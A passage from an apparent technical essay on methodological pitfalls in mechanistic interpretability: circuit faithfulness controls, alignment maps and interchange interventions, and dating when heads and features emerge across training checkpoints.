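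Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole circuits. They tested four published circuits from trained transformers and two that other researchers had built into a network by hand. For each circuit, they drew 100 random subnetworks, building each one by adding random paths from the input to the output until the subnetwork reached a given size. To pass, a circuit had to be significantly more faithful than 90% of random subnetworks, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100.

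All four published circuits beat much larger random subnetworks. Two of them, including the induction circuit, beat subnetworks with 30% of the model's edges. The other two, for comparing years and for indirect object identification (IOI), beat subnetworks with 90% of the edges. IOI is the task of working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to".

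Removing the circuits gave less consistent results. Each removal did more damage than removing random edges from outside the circuit, but not always more than removing random edges from the whole model. For the year and IOI circuits, patching every edge in the model did less damage than patching only the circuit, though this didn't happen with zero ablation. Patching every edge may do less damage because it makes the model behave normally on the second prompt, while patching some edges mixes activations from two prompts in a way the model has never encountered. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit. They also found that they could remove about half the edges in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

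These tests are good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary parts of the model. Like other comparisons within a single trained model, they cannot show that training produced the circuits.

### Searching for a circuit can create one

An untrained network performs at chance, but parts of it may do better. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues set some of the weights in randomly initialised image classifiers to zero and left the rest at their initial values. They chose which weights to keep based on how each had changed in a trained copy of the network. The resulting networks classified 86% of MNIST digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

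In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues searched a large random network for an accurate subnetwork without using a trained copy. They gave every weight an adjustable score, used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained the scores while keeping the weights fixed. The subnetwork they found was as accurate on ImageNet as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way.

Choosing which random weights to keep is a powerful form of training, even when their values never change. For example, if a network must multiply a signal by 0.7, it might have ten parallel routes that multiply the signal by random numbers between −1 and 1. Of the 1,024 possible selections of routes, at least one will usually give a total within 0.01 of 0.7. With enough spare routes, selection alone can produce almost any weight the network requires.

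Circuit discovery also selects which components to keep, so it could in principle assemble a circuit that the full network never used. How serious this is depends partly on the number of choices in the search. Selecting among GPT-2 small's 144 heads involves 144 yes-or-no choices, while pruning individual weights involves millions. It also depends on the goal, since a search for the subnetwork that does the task best has more room to build a new solution than one designed to match the full model's outputs, including its mistakes.

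Pruning can also change how much the remaining components affect the output. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, so if pruning removes most of what other components wrote there, the rescaling enlarges what is left. A component that barely affects the full model's answer could then determine the pruned model's answer.

The obvious control is to run the same search, with the same number of choices, on the step-0 checkpoint. The floor effect doesn't prevent this comparison, because the search can raise the untrained network's performance. If the best circuit in the untrained network does about as well as the one in the trained network, the performance is due to the search. Researchers can also adapt control tasks from probing by searching the trained model for a circuit that does something arbitrary, such as predicting one unrelated word after male names and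 another after female names.

A search that finds a real circuit may not have found the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind this kind of research: that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. Even if both hold, the explanation need not be unique. The paper showed that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

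Networks that behave identically can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that all classified sequences without error as containing an odd or even number of ones. For every set of hidden units, it measured how often copying the set's activations from another input changed the output accordingly. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads on IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models that differed only in seed. Testing every subset avoids the risk that a search found one that worked by chance, but it is feasible only for a few components.

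The score that guides the search can be misleading too. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from trained models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automated methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often.

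The ranking also depended on what replaced the rest of the network. Geng and colleagues altered published circuits by swapping some of their components for others. On the year-comparison task, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. They attribute many of these errors to the unfamiliar inputs that the remaining components receive. When they restored selected signals from the full model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

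Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close decision. Their check on new prompts also runs the circuit with resampled activations, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly. Still, a trained network's circuit might beat an untrained one's under zero ablation and lose under resampling, so faithfulness comparisons should use both methods.

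### Alignment maps

Some researchers start from an algorithm instead of a circuit and ask whether the network implements it. A simple algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving the object was mentioned first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name. In "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the giver is the second person mentioned, so the answer is Anna.

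To test whether the network has such a variable, a researcher takes another prompt in which the giver is the first person named: "Carl and Dora met outside. Carl gave a key to". If the algorithm uses this prompt's value of the variable while processing the first prompt, its answer changes from Anna to Ben. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations and checks whether the network now gives Ben a higher probability than Anna. "Ben gave it to Ben" is an odd sentence, so the network is unlikely to answer Ben merely because it sounds natural.

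The difficulty is knowing which part of the activations to swap. An alignment map, written φ, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and sets some of them aside for the variable. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations on the first and second prompts, the swap is

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(swap[φ(*h*₁), φ(*h*₂)]),

where "swap" keeps the coordinates of *h*₁ except those set aside for the variable, which it takes from *h*₂. The inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the rest of the network runs from there. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, on prompts held out for testing, after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Guessing between the two names would score 50%.

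A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map φ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest φ assigns the variable to individual neurons. A linear φ can rotate the activations first, so that the variable can occupy any set of directions. A non-linear φ can itself be a neural network, provided it is invertible.

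### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, the test is empty for networks that meet five conditions. For any algorithm that solves the task, some map gives perfect IIA. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
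3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough, in width and depth, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron in each layer left over.
5. The network already solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Different inputs produce different activations, so the activations identify the input, and the map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. It stores each variable in its own coordinate and keeps the other information elsewhere. A swap then creates combinations of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The inverse map can send each of these combinations to any activation that yields the answer the algorithm requires. Condition 3 guarantees that such activations exist, and there are uncountably many for each answer. Since there are only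 countably many combinations, each can be sent to a different activation, which keeps the map invertible.

In this construction the map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the right output when the map supplies a suitable activation.

The fifth condition is necessary because, without a swap, applying φ and then φ⁻¹ changes nothing, so no map can correct the network's ordinary answers. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1, assuming perfectly precise arithmetic, but the fifth condition still excludes nearly all untrained networks from their theorem. The evidence about untrained networks therefore comes from experiments, although the abstract's statement that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm" is easy to read as covering them.

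### High scores in random networks

In their first experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a small MLP that takes four short vectors and has to decide whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. They gave the MLP random weights and trained alignment maps for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps reached high scores only as the MLP's training progressed.

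A later experiment tested the indirect object identification (IOI) algorithm on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half the coordinates in a middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task. With a non-linear map, all four had near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) before training. After full training, the two smaller models scored lower than they had with random weights.

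Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training, where it began to solve IOI at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including step 0, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model. When they repeated the experiment with five other seeds, the non-linear map failed on one, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

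Untrained networks can score this well despite the fifth condition because IIA counts only answers given after a swap and excludes the network's answers to the original prompts, which are usually no better than guesses. A swap between two different prompts nearly always produces a combination that neither prompt would produce alone, and the inverse map can turn that combination into an activation that makes the network output the right name.

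With a non-linear map, an untrained network has almost the opposite problem to the floor effect, because the intervention itself supplies the ability that the network lacks. Near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with such a map in a trained Pythia model is therefore no evidence that training produced the variable, or that the model has it at all.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. For this algorithm, non-linear maps scored about 50% on new inputs, even with the trained MLP. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't exceed 55%. A low IIA may therefore mean only that the map was too small.

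### The reply from linearity

Defenders of alignment maps can restrict them to linear functions, as most studies already do. A linear map can rotate activations but can't carry out a complicated computation on them. If networks represent variables as directions in activation space, this restriction prevents the map from doing the network's computation itself, and the map can still find every variable the network represents.

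Sutter and colleagues have evidence that it helps. They used a task with three yes-or-no facts, P, Q and R, each about whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, then answers yes if either is true. Another computes "P or R", then answers yes if that and Q are both true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different internal variables. They trained one network to use each algorithm, then tested both networks for both algorithms. The table gives approximate IIA in the layer where they had placed the variables.

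| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for the first algorithm | IIA for the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Second algorithm | Linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear map didn't distinguish between the algorithms. This is a fairer test than comparing a trained network with an untrained one, because all the networks can do the task.

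The comparison with untrained networks is weaker for linear maps than it first appears. A linear map can move the variable from one prompt to another, but the rest of the network must then turn it into the right name, which an untrained network can't do. In the Pythia experiment, IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, so much of the difference between step 0 and the end of training may be the floor effect again. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests to Sutter and colleagues that linear maps, too, can learn part of the task.

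Whether the restriction is justified depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences non-linearly. The lack of examples in large models is only moderate evidence for linear storage, because researchers who search with linear tools would tend to miss them. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of their Pythia results but say they can't justify it formally.

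Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although verb number in English doesn't depend on gender. Pure rotations, the kind of linear map in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, were too restricted to find meaningful representations in some harder tasks, but adding a more flexible linear step made spurious links more likely. If a rotation fails and a more flexible map then succeeds, researchers therefore have more reason to distrust the result.

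### The reply from generalisation

Another defence is to require a map to work on inputs unlike its training data. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a successful map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map scored reasonably high.

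This is probably because an untrained network represents each name as a vector unrelated to the others. The map has to learn separately how to recognise each name and how to make the network output it, and what it learns doesn't help with a name it has never seen. The trained network already handles names in a shared way, so the map only needs to find the information about who is giving.

Testing on new names makes the untrained control useful again, because only the trained network passed, whereas both networks passed with shared names and their scores could not be used to detect an effect of training. The non-linear map's success on shared names also shows that the floor alone does not prevent a high score in the untrained network. The result comes from one task and one model, though, and a larger map or more varied training names might still succeed on random weights.

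Generalisation to new inputs also does not show which algorithm the network uses. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA on newly drawn test vectors for the algorithm that the network had not been trained to use. Success on new inputs can rule out a map that has memorised its training examples, but a map that has learned to compute the wrong algorithm will also generalise.

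## Dating a component's emergence from checkpoints

Comparing a trained network with its step-0 checkpoint shows whether a score rose, but not how. The score may have jumped early, risen gradually throughout training, or risen and fallen several times. Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to say when a component formed, how suddenly, or alongside which ability, and their answer can depend on how they use those checkpoints.

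Induction heads are the best-known case. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and scored each checkpoint for in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement in this score came early in training, in the same period that induction heads appeared, and the training loss had a visible bump then. The architectural change described earlier altered when induction heads could form, and the improvement shifted with them. Much of the case for linking the heads to in-context learning therefore depends on when each emerged, and later studies have shown that such dating is prone to error.

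### When a score is above chance

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens each, saved 30 checkpoints per model and plotted the best prefix-matching score at each checkpoint. They varied the context size, the number of tokens the model reads at once. With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the best heads scored quite high, but their scores barely changed across checkpoints.

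To find out how high a head could score by chance, they simulated heads that divide their attention at random, with every possible division equally likely. To beat chance at the 1% significance level, a head had to score above 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. They concluded that none of the three settings had produced induction heads.

A longer context lowers the threshold because it spreads attention over more tokens and averages the score over more positions. For fifty random tokens repeated once, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of about 0.02. Using a fixed cutoff of 0.3 would pass nearly half of all random heads at a context length of 4, and would date real induction heads too late at long contexts.

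These thresholds are for a single head. In the smallest models, at least one of 16 independent random heads would pass about 15% of the time.

At a context of 4, a previous-token head would get a perfect prefix-matching score, so no threshold could exclude it. The test sequence is then two random tokens repeated once, such as "lamp river lamp river", and the token just after the first "lamp" is also the token just before the second.

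### Choosing a definition and a clock

Suppose a head scores 0.02 until step 1,000, climbs steadily to 0.80 by step 3,000 and then stays there. Aoyama and colleagues would fit three straight lines to this curve and date the head to the first bend, at step 1,000. Someone using a threshold of 0.4 would date it to about step 1,970. Others have used the point where the curve is steepest, which here could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

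The date also depends on whether researchers measure the head or the model. In the example run that Aoyama and colleagues plotted, accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the best head's score. A prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first, so accuracy stays at zero even while that token climbs from 50,257th place to second.

Time itself can be counted in training steps or in tokens. From 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues estimated that induction heads start to form after

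*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

steps, where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the context size. The number of parameters made no significant difference. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives these dates:

| Sequences per batch | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 780 | 410 million |

A model trained with large batches forms induction heads after fewer steps but more tokens than one trained with small batches. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature about when these heads form. Aoyama and Wilcox found them forming anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens into training, a much wider range than Olsson and colleagues reported.

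Combining dates from different studies can also make a component appear to emerge before one it depends on. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences and its context of 2,048 tokens, the formula puts the start of induction heads at about step 390. Yet *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* dated previous-token attention in Pythia to somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000, and an induction head normally depends on a previous-token head. The dates probably conflict because the first marks the first bend in a fitted curve on random tokens, while the second marks a marked rise in attention on English stories. The formula may also be inaccurate for any single model. To show which of two components came first, a researcher has to measure both on the same checkpoints, with the same definition of onset.

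### The same head in another run

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* compared nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes at 16 checkpoints. For each network, it plotted the highest average attention that any head gave to the previous token. Between seeds of the same size, these curves had an average correlation of 0.99. In larger models, the curves began to rise slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A head's index within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads with their weights would not change the network's behaviour.

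A head keeps its index within a single run, so researchers can follow it across checkpoints, but a curve of the highest score at each checkpoint doesn't track a particular head. One head may score highest at step 1,000 and another at step 5,000, and the curve could still rise smoothly. The study also measured only attention and ablated nothing, so its dates are for the emergence of an attention pattern rather than a function in the network.

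In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) tested how often heads at the same positions specialise in different training runs. They trained video diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise and use some of their attention heads to pass information between the 16 frames of a clip. In two runs of a 760-million-parameter model, they identified 16 and 23 heads, respectively, whose attention had become much more concentrated on particular frames. The two sets shared five positions, compared with 0.82 expected by chance.

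All five heads selected in both runs were in the first block of layers. In each run, eight of that block's 16 heads were selected, so some overlap was expected, and the two sets matched no better than chance. One head in the block attended mainly to the next frame in the first run and to the previous frame in the second. The first block's tendency to specialise was therefore reproducible without the role of any particular head being so.

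### Tracing a finished head backwards

Researchers commonly date a component by finding the best head in the finished network and looking up its score at earlier checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for the IOI task, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. They replaced each head's output in the finished Pythia 160M with its average and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. This head attends from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The table gives the share of its attention on that mention at earlier steps.

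| Step | Attention on the second mention (%) |
|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 84.9 |
| 5,000 | 69.2 |
| 143,000 | 93.4 |

The attention fell, jumped, fell again and recovered. With only the first and last rows, a reader would probably imagine a steady climb.

Backward tracing also tends to produce a rise even when nothing has formed. Suppose the scores of 144 heads drift up and down at random, with no trend. The head that finishes highest will typically end about 2.6 standard deviations above where it started and be about 1.3 above at the halfway point, so it appears to have risen steadily. A jump from 0.9% to 84.9% in 1,000 steps is far too large to be drift, but many published rises are smaller. Using separate prompts to choose the head and to trace it removes measurement noise but not drift. To test for drift, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure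 in other training runs.

The method also can only find heads that matter at the end of training. Pythia 160M preferred the right one of the two names on about 50% of prompts at the start and nearly 100% at the end, but on only 31.7% at step 2,000. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period. Nine other training runs, which varied the seed, the order of the data or the starting weights, all had the same dip, with an average low point of 27.7%.

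The head from the table was almost inactive at step 2,000, so tracing it cannot explain why the model favoured the wrong name then. Dahiya and Blondin therefore searched again at that checkpoint and found a set of 21 heads whose outputs favoured the repeated name. Replacing those outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name reduced the model's preference for the wrong name. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads favoured the new name instead, so the heads were copying the name they read. Later in training, the same set helped the model choose the correct name.

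So the dip came from two processes that developed at different times, first copying and then suppression. Dahiya and Blondin also put the suppressing head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, so the head's later training was enough to correct many of the errors, but not all.

The choice of layer can affect how an ability appears to develop across checkpoints. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a word's activations in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In the 14-million-parameter model, layer 3 did best at the end of training. Its score was close to its final value by step 2,000, then dipped between steps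 5,000 and 50,000. When they used the best layer at each checkpoint, the curve was somewhat smoother. Part of the dip may therefore mean that the information was temporarily easier to read in another layer, not that the model had lost it.

The choice between following layer 3 and taking the best layer at each checkpoint depends on whether the question is about that layer or the whole model. But taking the best layer also picks up any layer that scored well by luck.

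### Averages over heads, test items and seeds

An average can also leave out information, as the video networks show. Ha and colleagues scored how concentrated each head's attention was. The score is 0 when attention is spread evenly over the frames and approaches 1 as attention concentrates on a single frame. The table shows the main 760-million-parameter run.

| Heads | Step 1,000 | Step 95,000 |
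|---|---|---|
| 16 selected heads | 0.258 | 0.488 |
| Other 432 heads | 0.252 | 0.096 |
| All 448 heads | 0.252 | 0.110 |

The bottom row alone would suggest that attention had become less specialised. The top row shows a rise, but this was guaranteed because Ha and colleagues selected its 16 heads partly for score increases of more than 0.1. The better evidence is that all nine runs contained such heads and that individual attention maps changed in recognisable ways. One head's attention to the current frame rose from 6% at step 1,000, equivalent to an even spread over 16 frames, to 76% at step 95,000. Larger attention logits can also raise the concentration score without changing which frames a head prefers. When the team ablated ten selected heads, their measure of video quality did not change detectably, so they had dated an attention pattern without establishing its function.

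Averaging over test items can make sudden changes look gradual. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a string followed by a copy missing its last token, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was the missing token. On a single string, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. But within the same model, the jump came at different times for different strings. If ten strings jumped at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, average accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points at a time and look like slow learning.

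They suspected that a model learns how to copy at a single point in training, but learns at different points when to copy different strings. To test this, they found the 16 attention heads most responsible for the jump on each string. In the 410-million-parameter model, the sets for two strings overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets. This fits their suggestion, but much of each set was specific to one string. A single date for "the copying circuit" would therefore depend on which strings the researcher used.

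Dates also varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. This seems to conflict with the very regular timing of previous-token attention across Pythia seeds, and with the induction-head dates of Aoyama and colleagues, which hardly varied over three seeds. The results are compatible if the heads form on a similar schedule but differ slightly in strength. A small difference in strength can decide whether a token ranks first or second among 50,000, which can move the date for that string by thousands of steps.

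Baherwani and colleagues also have causal evidence connecting the two kinds of date. They took the attention patterns of a few heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the jump in the right token's probability, so the change in attention contributed to the new ability.

### Components that appear and vanish

A component can also form and disappear before training ends. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained to label a new example after seeing several labelled ones. The model can use the labels in the prompt, which is in-context learning, or recall the right label from training. Chan and colleagues had identified training data that strongly encouraged in-context learning, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps, when the ability was still present. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context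 Learning in Transformers* (2023) continued training in the same setting for much longer. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while recall improved and the training loss kept falling. This happened even when the prompt always contained enough information to solve the task.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning can be a mixture. Its model ended up choosing among the labels in the prompt based on which label it had learned to match with each example in training. In-context learning and this mixed strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the balance gradually shifting to the mixed strategy, so neither has a natural start or end date.

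*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes an explanation from earlier work for why a useful ability might fade. For rare classes, copying from the prompt is at first more accurate than memory. After the model has seen enough examples of a class, memory becomes more accurate, and the model relies on it instead.

A researcher who compared only the step-0 checkpoint with the finished model would find no in-context learning in either, and might conclude that training had never produced it. These studies measured behaviour, though, and a head can remain after the behaviour it supported has disappeared. To learn whether the heads also disappeared, researchers would need to score the heads themselves.

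Features are harder to track across checkpoints than heads. A head has a fixed index, but a feature is a direction that an SAE has to find, and SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint number their features differently. Matching the features afterwards is unreliable, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn partly different features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) therefore fitted a single crosscoder to the output matrix across all checkpoints, so that each feature keeps its index throughout training. The length of a feature's direction vector at a checkpoint determines how far the feature can move the logits there, so a feature emerges as its vector lengthens and decays as it shortens.

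The crosscoder solves the matching problem partly by assumption, because it treats a feature as the same one if it applies to similar tokens at different checkpoints, even if its direction has changed completely. Shrinkage, which affects crosscoders for fine-tuned models, could also make a feature seem to appear later than it did.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to the activations of Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Features that detected single tokens or had no clear interpretation tended to fade. Features for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, emerged and grew stronger, even after accuracy had levelled off.

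Some features were present at all three checkpoints, but this doesn't show that they were learned early in training. The model had already taken almost 500 training steps by the first checkpoint, so these features may have formed during those steps or been present in the starting weights. Their presence in the starting weights is a realistic possibility for single-token features, since SAEs find many of them in Pythia models with random weights. A researcher would have to include the step-0 checkpoint in the crosscoder to distinguish the two cases.

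### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

Pythia's 154 checkpoints are unusually useful for dating a component's emergence, but few of them fall in the period when the best-studied heads form. The developers saved the model at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Only three checkpoints fall in the window from step 512 to step 2,000. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens, twice as many as Aoyama and colleagues used for an entire training run. They also point out that the earliest saved copy of OLMo had already trained on 4 billion tokens. Its induction heads had probably formed by then, so a researcher would find them at every checkpoint and could say only that they formed early.

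Baherwani and colleagues date an ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. An ability that a Pythia model acquires between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is therefore dated to step 1,500, with an error of up to 500 steps. The jump will also look instantaneous, whether it took ten steps or 900. Fixing either problem requires saving checkpoints more often. Dahiya and Blondin used another copy of Pythia 160M with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, which let them place its lowest point at step 2,850.

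Closer observation can also show that an apparently single event has several stages. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers, in which earlier work had identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads. The induction circuit formed over two stages of training, which ended at steps 9,000 and 17,500 of a run of about 50,000. Dating the circuit's emergence to step 9,000 would be as defensible as dating it to step 17,500. Four training runs with different seeds went through broadly similar changes.

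Even with good data, the scale of a plot's horizontal axis affects how sudden a change looks. Researchers often use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the step number takes up the same width. The table shows how much of the axis two rises would occupy in a run of 143,000 steps, if the logarithmic axis starts at step 1.

| The score rises between | Share of an ordinary axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
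|---|---|---|
| Steps 500 and 2,000 | 1% | 12% |
| Steps 70,000 and 140,000 | 49% | 6% |

The early rise looks nearly vertical and the late one gradual on a linear axis, but the late one looks steeper on a logarithmic axis. A claim that a component emerged abruptly should therefore include the number of steps or tokens the rise took, rather than rely on the shape of the curve. A logarithmic axis also cannot show step 0, so plots often omit the starting weights, which matter most for deciding whether training produced the component.

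Statistical tests can have the same problem. Ha and colleagues looked for changes in trend with a test that treats consecutive checkpoints as equally far apart, although most of theirs were spaced logarithmically. Their simulations suggested that the test flagged too many heads, so they used it only for a first screening and relied on the size of the change and whether it recurred across runs.

### Four curves with the same ends

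The following invented prefix-matching scores are for one head in each of four networks. All four start at 0.02 and end at 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

| Step | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
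| 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Comparing the first and last rows is enough to establish that training raised each head's score from 0.02 to 0.80.

Head A formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. It is the only one of the four with a reasonably exact date, though its rise could have taken up to 1,000 steps.

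Head B has no date of emergence worth reporting. Its score was already several times the even-attention level at step 500 and was still rising at the end. A threshold of 0.3 would put its emergence just before step 5,000 and a threshold of 0.5 at about step 17,000, but nothing particular happened at either point.

Head C formed before step 500. The table can't show whether it formed suddenly, because it has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 500.

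Head D appeared, disappeared and came back. The later head may not work the same way as the earlier one, even though it has the same index and nearly the same score. A researcher could test this by putting the head's step 2,000 weights into the finished network and checking whether the head still copies.

Suppose that all four networks became good at completing repeated phrases between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and remained good at it. The timing makes head A a plausible cause, and ablating it at step 2,000 would test this. Head C already had its attention pattern before the improvement, so some other part of the network that the ability needed must have been missing. Head B was still weak at step 2,000, so other heads are more likely to be responsible. Head D could have caused the improvement, but by step 5,000 something else must have been sustaining it.

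If the developers had saved only steps 0, 5,000 and 100,000, heads A and C would look almost identical. Head D would appear to have first formed after step 5,000, although it had already formed and disappeared by then.
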